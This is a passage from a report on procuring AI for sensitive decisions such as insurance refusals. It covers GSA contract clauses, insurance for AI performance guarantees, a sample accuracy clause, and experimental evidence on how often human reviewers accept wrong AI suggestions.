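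A second draft followed in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, note that this draft kept the unannounced tests but required the government to reveal its benchmarks if it penalised a contractor for biased AI. The draft also capped decommissioning costs. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), it required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause. It made the duty on truthfulness stricter by requiring contractors to "ensure" truthfulness.

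Industry groups still objected. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that the draft left the cap blank for each contracting officer to fill in, so bidders couldn't price the risk, and that it set no period for fixing problems. The Coalition also said that the big model developers offer standard terms and don't negotiate them for one contractor's customer. BSA, a software trade group, likewise said that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to those developers.

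GSA issued the final wording on 28 September 2026. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* describes the main changes from June, which the table shows alongside the March draft.

| | March draft | June draft | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on accuracy | Commercial efforts to ensure truthfulness | Must ensure truthfulness | Reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy |
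| Government's own tests | At any time | At any time | Still allowed |
| Suspension | Until problems are fixed | Until problems are fixed | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, no cap | Cap left blank for each contract | Up to 25% of the affected order |
| Notice of a change that makes outputs worse | 7 days after finding it | 7 days after finding it | 7 days |

The issued clause also requires contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model. If the developer withdraws a model, the contractor has five business days from the developer's notice to tell the government, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). This largely addresses the complaint that contractors can't give notice of a developer's decisions.

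The clause has applied since 19 October 2026 to new GSA solicitations in which a large language model is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. Its wording could still change, because formal rulemaking is a separate process, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). The government's tests remain loosely defined. For example, the government can test for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that phrase could mean very different things to different people.

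The clause overrides conflicting commercial terms (Mondaq, *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*, 2026), but that may not help an agency much on accuracy. OpenAI's agreement for federal agencies expressly declines to promise accurate outputs, and a vendor can make reasonable efforts to be accurate without promising to succeed. The government is protected mainly by its rights to test the system and stop using it. A private buyer could ask for both rights, and should add a pass mark for the tests, which GSA left out.

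### Published templates

Buyers can start from the model contractual clauses for AI that a group of public procurement specialists, supported by the European Commission, updated in March 2025. The clauses are voluntary. The full version, for high-risk systems, follows the EU AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight, and a lighter version covers other systems. In the full version, the parties can specify the level of accuracy and how to measure it. But the clauses leave acceptance, payment and liability to the main contract, so any specific remedy for missing that level has to be written there.

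The GovAI Coalition, a network of American public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, takes a lighter approach. Its AI FactSheet is a form on which the vendor describes how it trained and tested the system, how well the system performs and where it works badly. The coalition also publishes a vendor agreement to attach to a purchase contract. The FactSheet suits a small city with no AI lawyer, and vendors have little reason to object to filling it in, but it is mainly a disclosure tool. A buyer could request the FactSheet from every bidder, then write the winner's figures into the contract as minimum performance requirements.

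### Insurance for performance, and insurers' exclusions

A vendor that is too small to cover the cost of a failed guarantee can insure it. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has covered AI vendors' performance guarantees since 2018. The vendor promises its customer a certain score, and Munich Re examines the system and its test record and sets a premium. If the system misses the score, the vendor owes the customer an agreed sum and Munich Re bears the cost. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering warranties in 2023 on AI products that it had assessed. In 2025 it added a liability policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that can pay out when a system's performance gets much worse. Armilla's chief executive gave the example of a system whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.

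These policies make a refund much cheaper to promise than full compensation. If the deployer's software has a one in ten chance of falling a point short, the expected cost of insuring a refund of the $50,000 fee is $5,000, before the underwriter's margin, compared with $100,000 for full cover.

The buyer should read the insurance policy as well as the warranty. A policy that pays only after a ten-point drop would pay nothing for a one-point shortfall, however much the shortfall cost the buyer. The buyer should also ask that the insurer pay it directly, in case the vendor goes bankrupt. An underwriter's assessment has some value of its own, because an underwriter that is too generous loses money. But underwriters have reason to keep coverage limits low, because one bad model update could produce claims on many policies at once.

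Other insurers are withdrawing cover for this risk. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted an exclusion for almost any use of AI in professional and directors' liability policies. Berkley's exclusion matters more here, because a wrongly refused patient might well sue the health insurer for a professional failure. If the vendor's policy has such an exclusion, the vendor's indemnity is worth only what the vendor itself can pay. The deployer should ask to see the vendor's policy and check its own at the next renewal.

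### A sample clause

The clause below makes a promise about one narrow task, which is the kind a vendor is most likely to sign. Because it uses 95% intervals, a score can fall between a clear pass and a clear breach. Such a score counts as a failure at acceptance, when the buyer can still walk away, but not as a breach later, when money is at stake. The figures are illustrative, and a lawyer would need to adapt the wording to local law.

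1. Task. The Software reports whether the file for a spinal scan request records at least six weeks of physiotherapy.
2. Test set. The Customer draws recent requests at random until it has 1,000 files that contain this record. It separately draws 300 such files that are handwritten or translated. The Vendor must not have seen any of them before. Two people read each file independently, without seeing the Software's answer, and a third settles any disagreement.
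3. Measure. The score is the share of these files in which the Software finds the record, before any human review of its answer. A missing answer counts as an error.
4. Floor. The floor is 97% for the 1,000 files and 92% for the 300 files.
5. Interval. The Customer must accept the Software only if the lower end of the 95% interval reaches both floors, which takes 981 and 286 right answers. In later tests, the Vendor is in breach if the upper end is below either floor, which means 959 or fewer right answers, or 266 or fewer. If a later score falls between these limits, the Customer may test again on new files.
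6. Timing. The parties repeat the test every year and before any change to the model or its instructions takes effect. The Vendor gives 60 days' notice of a change and keeps the old version available until the test is complete.
7. Remedy. If the Vendor is in breach, the Customer may suspend use immediately and pays no fees while it does. The Vendor must correct the fault within 30 days. It must also pay for the Customer to reread every request refused for lack of physiotherapy since the last test the Software passed, up to two years' fees. If the Software then fails a new test, the Customer may end the contract and recover the fees it has paid since that last pass.
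8. Exclusions. The test leaves out pages that a person cannot read. The Vendor is not liable for errors that it proves resulted from the Customer's changes to the Software or from use for another task. The quality of the Customer's human review does not affect the score or the remedy in paragraph 7.

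## How often reviewers accept wrong suggestions in experiments

A contract can exclude the reviewer from the accuracy score, but the reviewer still decides whether a wrong suggestion reaches the patient. Researchers have tested how well people catch wrong suggestions by giving them cases with known answers and planting mistakes in the advice. Doctors, teachers and paid online workers all accepted a substantial share of the mistakes. But the share varies so much between experiments that an insurer can't take any single figure as its own clinicians' detection rate.

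### How researchers measure the effect

The cleanest design tests how accurately people judge cases with no advice, with correct advice and with wrong advice. The loss from wrong advice is their accuracy with no advice minus their accuracy with wrong advice.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to work out why patients in short written cases could not breathe properly. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A normal AI model raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points. A model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it from that 73% by about 11 points.

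Many experiments have no group without advice, so they compare people given wrong advice with people given correct advice. This gap is larger than the harm from wrong advice alone, because it also includes the benefit of correct advice. Measured this way, the effect in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment would have been 14 points instead of 11. In other experiments, the two measures could differ by much more.

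*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions didn't necessarily lower their accuracy by 60 points, because correct suggestions may also have raised it. If they would have rated 60% of the same mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by 40 points and correct ones raised it by 20.

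Some studies record only how often people agree with the AI, which is even harder to interpret. Suppose a clinician and a system each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right on 81% of the questions and both be wrong on 1%, so they will agree 82% of the time even if the clinician never sees the system's answers.

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) uses data from four studies of medical diagnosis, in which 330 clinicians made over 15,000 decisions about MRI scans, heart tracings, X-rays and endoscopy. Clinicians and AI agreed in up to 81% of cases, but the AI's influence on the quality of decisions varied greatly between tasks. With MRI scans, clinicians tended to stick to their own first answer, which limited any benefit from the AI.

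Campagner and colleagues also argue that counting how often people change their minds is not enough, since a change can be for the better or the worse. To tell which, a researcher needs to know for each case whether the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer were right. The narrow measure of automation bias described earlier requires all three facts, so an insurer can't calculate it from logs that don't record a first answer.

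### Physicians given wrong advice

Before generative AI, the usual estimate came from Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review of clinical software. Rosbach and colleagues report its finding that clinicians replaced a correct answer with the software's wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice raised the risk of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26% in relative terms, for example from 20% to about 25%.

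Most of that software gave a short answer to a narrow question. Newer trials use chatbots, which give a whole argument for a diagnosis, and participants who have had some warning that the advice may be wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes these errors as clinically significant and reports that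 about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

Three other physicians, who didn't know which group a participant was in, scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The participants' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

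The effect on the three cases with errors was probably much larger than 14 points. Both groups had sound advice on the other three cases, so if they scored the same on those, the difference on the cases with errors must have been about 28 points. Some physicians never consulted the model and so could not have been misled by it, which means the loss among those who did may have been nearer 40 points. These are rough estimates from a small trial.

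According to its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial had only two groups, and both had AI advice. It can't show whether physicians with a chatbot that is wrong half the time do worse than physicians with no chatbot. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped, but it did not help enough. That matters to a deployer that plans to use a course in AI literacy to meet the EU AI Act's requirement for trained reviewers.

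Physicians also miss errors in text they are about to send under their own names. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 practising primary care physicians a simulated inbox of patients' questions with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. Depending on the draft, 65% to 75% of the physicians missed the error, and 35% to 45% sent the reply unedited.

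Some of the physicians who missed an error had therefore edited the draft. A deployer that counts edits as evidence of review would assume they had checked the message, even though they improved its wording and left the mistake in. The figures measure how many errors got through, not how many the AI added, because the experiment did not include replies that physicians wrote from scratch, which would also have contained some mistakes.

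### When the errors come from a real model

Researchers who plant errors choose how obvious to make them. Rosbach and colleagues avoided this by using real mistakes from a working AI model. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants repeated the estimates with the model's prediction on screen.

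Some genetic tests need a tissue sample with at least 25% tumour cells to give a reliable result, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 38 of 560 judgements (7%), experts who had been right on their own followed the model's estimate and got the answer wrong. In another 29, experts who had been wrong on their own followed it and got the answer right.

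The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including those in which the model was right or the expert was wrong to begin with. This kind of error was possible only when the expert was first right and the model was wrong, so the rate among those cases was higher. If there were 150 such cases, to invent a figure, the experts would have given in a quarter of the time. But the 7% may also overstate the AI's influence. No group repeated the task without AI, and people who estimate the same thing twice often give different answers, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened anyway.

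Without time pressure, the experts' estimates were on average 13.6 percentage points from the truth when they worked alone and 11.7 points with the model. But when experts followed the model across the 25% line, the change was harmful more often than helpful. A vendor's evidence that users' estimates improved on average could mislead a deployer that makes yes-or-no decisions, because the outcome for the person affected depends on which side of the line the answer falls.

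The study also measured anchoring, which may help explain how experienced people reach wrong decisions. The pathologists' final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the model's prediction. A pathologist who first estimated 20% and then saw a prediction of 40% would therefore end up at roughly 29%. The pathologist may feel that this is a cautious compromise, but it has the same consequence for the patient as 40%. Predictions from a less accurate model had less influence, but they still affected the estimates.

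### Whether the AI label matters

People also accept bad advice from colleagues. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people treat AI differently. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10, and told some that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an algorithm. The work deserved an 8 in one version and a 2 in the other, so the grade was either too harsh or too lenient. Each teacher then gave the exercise a new grade.

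When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an algorithm ended up an average of 1.58 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.38 points for those who thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this distance by 0.30 points, or 22%, compared with 14% before the adjustment. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

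The experiment was large, and the task was about as easy as a review can be, because the page showed which of the five answers were right and a teacher only had to count them. Teachers who left the harsh grade low almost certainly saw this evidence, so they were probably deferring to the grade.

The AI label explains only a small part of that deference. The planted grade was three points too low, and teachers left slightly more than half of that error in place when the grade was labeled as AI-generated, compared with nearly half when they believed a colleague had given it. If an insurer replaced its software with a junior employee who wrote the same recommendations, most of the deference would remain.

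Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect to teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent. This explanation is less convincing than the main result because teachers answered the questions about competence after grading, so they may have been justifying the grades they had just given. They also rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to it because they thought it more able.

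Teachers were most inclined to let the algorithm's judgement stand when it was harsh, perhaps because they see strictness as a sign of rigour. This is relevant to sensitive decisions because a suggested refusal is also a harsh judgement. But nobody has shown that the same tendency carries over to insurance, where the reviewer works for the company that pays for the treatment. Teachers also left more of the lenient error in place than of the harsh one, whichever label they saw, so the experiment doesn't show that people are generally worse at correcting harsh mistakes.

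### Which mistakes people catch

Whether reviewers catch a mistake can depend more on the kind of mistake than on the reviewer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure. The researchers scored only the last seven, four of which had wrong suggestions.

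The workers caught 82% of the suggestions with a typing error, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of those that gave a real figure from the wrong year or category. But when spotting the error required understanding the rules about what counts as a company's emissions, they caught only 31%, although those rules were at the bottom of every screen.

The 31% may be due to guessing rather than automation bias. In another table, the suggestion was correct, but recognising this took knowledge of two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of workers accepted it. People who defer to AI should have done well on that table, so the low acceptance rate suggests that these workers didn't understand the question and were guessing.

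Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the insurer's staff alone wrongly refuse 2% of valid requests and the insurer wants to do no worse with the software. The software can then flag up to about 11% of valid requests if reviewers catch 82% of wrong refusals, but only 2.9% if they catch 31%. The example system flags 5%, so it easily meets the insurer's goal at the higher detection rate but misses it at the lower one. An insurer might reasonably expect a high detection rate when the software misreads a date and a low one when it misapplies a coverage rule, so it should not average the two.

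Beck and colleagues also required half of the workers to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, which led them to reject fewer suggestions. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. It was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it in the simple comparison, and the difference disappeared in the fuller analysis. For a deployer that mainly wants to prevent wrong refusals, the extra step would make the review worse, but the overall accuracy figure would not show it.

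A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. Seeing three wrong suggestions first, instead of three right ones, didn't make people more careful either.

Workers' attitudes towards AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, those more favourable towards it missed more errors, while sceptics caught more but also rejected more correct suggestions. Scepticism was an advantage in this experiment because more than half of the suggestions were wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, it could lower a reviewer's overall accuracy.

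### Expertise, time pressure and form

The table shows why a buyer should not rank these results by size. Each one uses a different comparison.

| Experiment | Participants | Wrong suggestions | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues | 457 hospital clinicians | From a biased model | No advice | Accuracy 11 points lower |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | Correct suggestions | Accuracy 37 to 60 points lower, depending on experience |
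| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 | Correct advice | Score 14 points lower over all six cases |
| Biro and colleagues | 20 physicians | Four drafts | None | 65–75% missed each error |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology professionals | The model's own errors | The same people alone | 7% of all judgements went from right to wrong |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 teachers | 1 of 1 | The same grade from a colleague | Remaining error 22% larger if the grade was harsh |
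| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | 4 of 7 | None | Caught 31–82%, depending on the error |

Comparisons within an experiment are more useful, and they suggest that experience in the task helps. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists were right 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 20% for inexperienced ones. Even the very experienced radiologists did far worse than they did with correct suggestions, when they were right 82% of the time. Among the pathology professionals, reliance on the model averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was about 0.18 lower for people with over 15 years' experience than for those with under five.

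Among Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those with a postgraduate degree, those under 51 and those who considered themselves good with technology. It had no clear effect on the others. The differences between these groups are too uncertain to justify selecting reviewers by age. Nor do the results support assuming that a reviewer who is comfortable with AI is better at finding its mistakes. Knowing the answer independently probably helps, and that knowledge comes from experience such as 20 years of reading tissue samples rather than from skill with chatbots.

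Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure, giving the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The share of judgements that went from right to wrong was the same with and without the countdown, but there were only 19 in each condition, too few to detect a moderate difference. In those cases, the final estimates were 28 points from the truth under time pressure and 19 points without it. Reliance on the model also rose under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54.

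More time doesn't guarantee a good review. The physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case, longer than many insurers could give a reviewer, and flawed advice still misled them. Among the online workers, time spent had almost no simple correlation with accuracy. After the researchers adjusted for other differences, slower workers caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. A minimum review time may therefore be necessary but not sufficient, since people can spend the time rereading the suggestion.

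*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. It also describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without AI.

An explanation of a model's suggestion helps a reviewer only if the reviewer can tell a good explanation from a bad one. Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With the biased model, clinicians' accuracy was 11 percentage points below the level without AI when they saw no explanations and 9 points below when they did. The difference was small enough to be chance, even though some of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

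Chatbots may make this harder, because they write wrong explanations as fluently as right ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this a plausible concern but found no study that tested it directly. The experiments here don't settle it either, because their tasks, errors and measures all differed. Biro and colleagues used finished text and found that most physicians missed each error, while Rosbach and colleagues used a single number and found few reversals. A proper test would give similar reviewers the same wrong answer, showing some a bare label and others a paragraph of confident prose.

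### When a person and an AI do worse than one of them alone

Automation bias does not necessarily make AI advice harmful overall. The effect on accuracy depends on how often the advice is wrong:

change in accuracy = (share of advice that is right × gain from right advice) − (share that is wrong × loss from wrong advice)

Suppose right advice adds 5 points to a reviewer's accuracy and wrong advice takes away 15. If the advice is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer gains 3 points. If it is wrong 30% of the time, the reviewer loses 1.

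A deployer also needs to know whether adding a reviewer improves on the AI's results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

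The average combines two opposite results. Adding the AI improved people's performance when they were better than it at the task, but when the AI was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI alone. Combinations also tended to do worse at making decisions than at creating something, such as text. Reviewing a suggested refusal is a decision, so the weaker results for decisions are the relevant ones.

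Reviewers without any automation bias can still lower accuracy by overruling the system when it is right. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's predictions and their own judgments as independent, though both came largely from the same X-ray. Their performance did improve when they had information about the patient that the AI lacked. This is probably the best argument for a human reviewer in many sensitive decisions, and it suggests giving the reviewer more information than the software had.

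AI may be improving relative to its human reviewers. epocrates, a medical reference service, summarises a more recent argument that radiology is the only field where doctors and AI work best together, because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians there. The evidence includes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for internal medicine physicians, who were tested on only a subset of the cases. Newer models have since replaced most of the models used in such tests. If AI is now better than the reviewer at more tasks, the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found implies that reviewers will more often make the overall result less accurate.

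That is a serious objection to mandatory human review, but it depends on counting all errors equally. In the running example, 90 of the insurer's 135 suggested refusals are right and 45 are wrong. Suppose a clinician overturns 20 of the wrong ones and 30 of the right ones. The number of correct outcomes falls from 90 to 80, so the review makes the system less accurate. But 20 patients now get treatment that their policy covers, while the insurer pays for 30 treatments it could have refused. Anyone who thinks a wrong refusal is much worse than a wrong approval would still want this clinician to review the suggestions.

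### What vignettes cannot show

Researchers usually plant errors at a higher rate than real ones occur, because they would otherwise need hundreds of cases per person to collect enough mistakes. In Pakistan, half of the recommendations shown to physicians in the flawed group were deliberately wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of reminders, also planted errors in three of six cases.

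People tend to miss rare things more often. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If reviewing suggestions works the same way, experiments overstate how many errors people catch in practice, and reviewers will be less attentive when the system is more accurate.

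How much this matters depends on which suggestions the reviewer checks. If the insurer's clinicians check only suggested refusals, a third of those in the example are wrong, which is close to the rate in the mammogram experiment. If they check all 1,000 suggestions, 5.5% are wrong. Exempting approvals from review gives the clinicians more time for each file, and may also keep them more alert because they see wrong suggestions more often.

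Some participants will take less care because no patient suffers if they get a vignette wrong, which would make experiments understate what they catch at work. But participants also know that someone is studying them, and many will suspect a trick. They don't have a manager who wants 60 files closed by the evening, or an employer that saves money when they agree with a refusal. These differences could make experiments overstate what reviewers catch. It isn't clear which effect is stronger, and the answer probably differs between a hospital and an insurer.

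Vignettes are also simpler than real cases. The teachers had a list of right and wrong answers, and the online workers had a single table. An insurer's clinician may have to find one physiotherapy note in a file of forty pages or more, and can miss an error by stopping the search too early. Real models may also make mistakes that researchers wouldn't think of planting. Current models are far ahead of GPT-4o and make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder for a person to see.

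Finally, the sessions are short. Each teacher graded one exercise, and the online workers spent about nine minutes on their ten tables. A reviewer who uses the same software for a year might learn where it goes wrong and protect patients from its mistakes, particularly if someone tells them how appeals turned out. Or they might see several hundred good suggestions in a row and start signing refusals without opening the files. An experiment that ends after ten cases can't show which will happen.

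## Setting up suggestion-only use with mandatory review

Reviewers in experiments missed many wrong suggestions, but a deployer controls several conditions that affect how many its own reviewers miss. It decides what the software can do without a person, who reviews the suggestions, what the reviewers see and how long they have. Researchers have tested changes to some of these conditions. A few worked moderately well, some had no measurable effect, and at least one seems to have made people reject good advice along with bad.

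### Removing the system's power to act

A written rule that a clinician must review every refusal is easy to break by accident, so the deployer should enforce it through the software's permissions. The AI's account can add a suggestion to a review queue, but only a reviewer's login can change the status of a request or send a letter. If a vendor's update then goes wrong, it will probably cause a delay instead of a batch of unreviewed refusals.

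Some ordinary features can undo this restriction. A timer may issue the suggested refusal if nobody acts before the legal deadline. A "select all" button may let a reviewer confirm fifty refusals with one click. The system may supply a finished letter for a refusal but make the reviewer type one for an approval. A buyer can check for the timer by submitting a test request and leaving it alone until the deadline passes.

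The insurer can let the software issue full approvals itself if both the law and the vendor's policy exempt favourable decisions from review. Partial approvals should still go to a human reviewer.

### Choosing the reviewers

Experience in the task protects reviewers against automation bias, but they seem to need a lot of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, moderately experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 81% of the time when the suggestion was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong. They did barely better than the inexperienced group. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast cancer assessment with 20 trainee radiologists, found that more advanced training cut the odds of automation bias to about a tenth. With so few participants, the true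 effect could be much smaller.

Shimabukuro (2026) describes an experiment in which people one standard deviation higher in trust in AI were 64% less likely to resist its faulty answers. An insurer that asks for volunteers for its new AI team will probably get the people who trust the software most. Hiring only sceptics isn't a good solution either, because they also rejected more correct suggestions in the experiment with emissions figures.

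Reviewers also need real authority. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that a clinician's presence is not enough without the knowledge, mental capacity, authority and opportunity to intervene. A nurse who needs a manager's signature to overturn a refusal, but not to confirm one, has less authority than the job description suggests, and so does a reviewer whose bonus depends on closing files quickly. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* notes that a reviewer who can't change anything may still make people trust the system more. A patient who believes a doctor considered the case may also be less likely to appeal.

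### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer who sees only an AI-written summary and a score can't catch a mistake in the summary. If the summary leaves out a patient's physiotherapy notes, a refusal for lack of physiotherapy will look correct. So the reviewer needs the source records, and the remaining choice is what else to show alongside them.

Explanations of the AI's suggestions help reviewers only under certain conditions. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task. The results in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* fit this pattern. Participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, and in both tasks a proposed answer is fairly easy to check. Those who saw a full explanation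 accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw none. Partial explanations, which the researchers hoped would make people think harder, also helped, but less than full ones.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, chose a task in which the AI's suggestions are hard to check. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing the AI's suggestion, which was wrong half the time by design. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI. Over the 12 cars, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about once on average, and from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one 0.6 times.

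People who found the AI more transparent followed more wrong advice overall. Transparency seemed to have some direct benefit, but it also went with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the result, which together outweighed the benefit. The study assigned explanations at random but measured transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so the links between them may not be causal. Receiving explanations correlated only weakly with following wrong advice (0.105), which could easily be chance. The study gives good reason to doubt that explanations prevent overreliance, but weaker evidence that they cause it.

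For the insurer, a useful explanation is a link to the page that supports the suggestion, because a clinician can read one page much faster than forty. Links work badly for refusals based on something missing. If the software suggests refusing a scan because the file contains no physiotherapy notes, there is no page to link to, and the clinician has to search the file. The screen should then list every document, including any that the software couldn't read, and provide a search box.

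### Warnings and accuracy ratings

Adding a warning that AI makes mistakes takes almost no effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested such warnings. Participants pretended to be clinicians and classified images of tissue by whether they contained more dark or light cells. An AI labelled 60 of the images and got ten wrong, all with the same mixture of cells.

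In the first experiment, with 175 students, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told another that 80% were correct, and gave the third no figure. On the images with wrong advice, the groups made errors 13%, 20% and 29% of the time. Only the first and third groups differed clearly, and the difference appeared in the second half of the AI-assisted task, as the students given no figure followed the AI more. Stating the error rate may therefore be better than stating the accuracy, but the experiment found no clear difference between the two.

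In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced the error rate on these images from 24–35% to 15–19%, depending on the type of mistake. The third experiment repeated the test with 243 people and found a much smaller effect. People who were warned made errors 32% of the time and those who weren't made errors 35% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had no AI made errors only 4% of the time.

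The warning may have had a delayed benefit. After the researchers switched off the AI, people who had used it without a warning still made its characteristic mistake 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for people who had never used it. Only the unwarned group did clearly worse than people who had never used the AI. This is a concern for a deployer that plans to rely on its reviewers if it suspends the software, because they may have learned the software's mistakes.

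The warnings did not noticeably make people reject correct suggestions, so there is little reason to leave them out. But a warning does little to meet an insurer's duty of review, because a reviewer can know how often a system is wrong without knowing which suggestions to doubt. In the first experiment, students who were given no accuracy figure later estimated that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they had followed its mistakes more than anyone else.

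*Behavioral nudges*, small changes to how a choice appears on the screen, can supply that missing information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, from the team behind the trial in Pakistan, tested one with 72 physicians trained in AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was an average from three AI models of different families.

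The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9. If the nudge made no difference on the three sound cases, the gain on the flawed ones was about 15 points. That is the most encouraging result for a deployer whose reviewers are professionals, though the trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light caused the gain.

The errors in the trial may also have been easier for the traffic light to flag than the errors models make on their own. The researchers planted them in ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models were not particularly likely to make the same mistakes. When a model makes a mistake on its own, perhaps because a case is unusual, other models may make it too, and the light will be green. A reviewer who has learned to trust the light could then be less careful than one without it. Before using such a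 rating, the insurer should run it on the files from its local test and count how many of the wrong suggestions it flags.

### Deciding before or after seeing the suggestion

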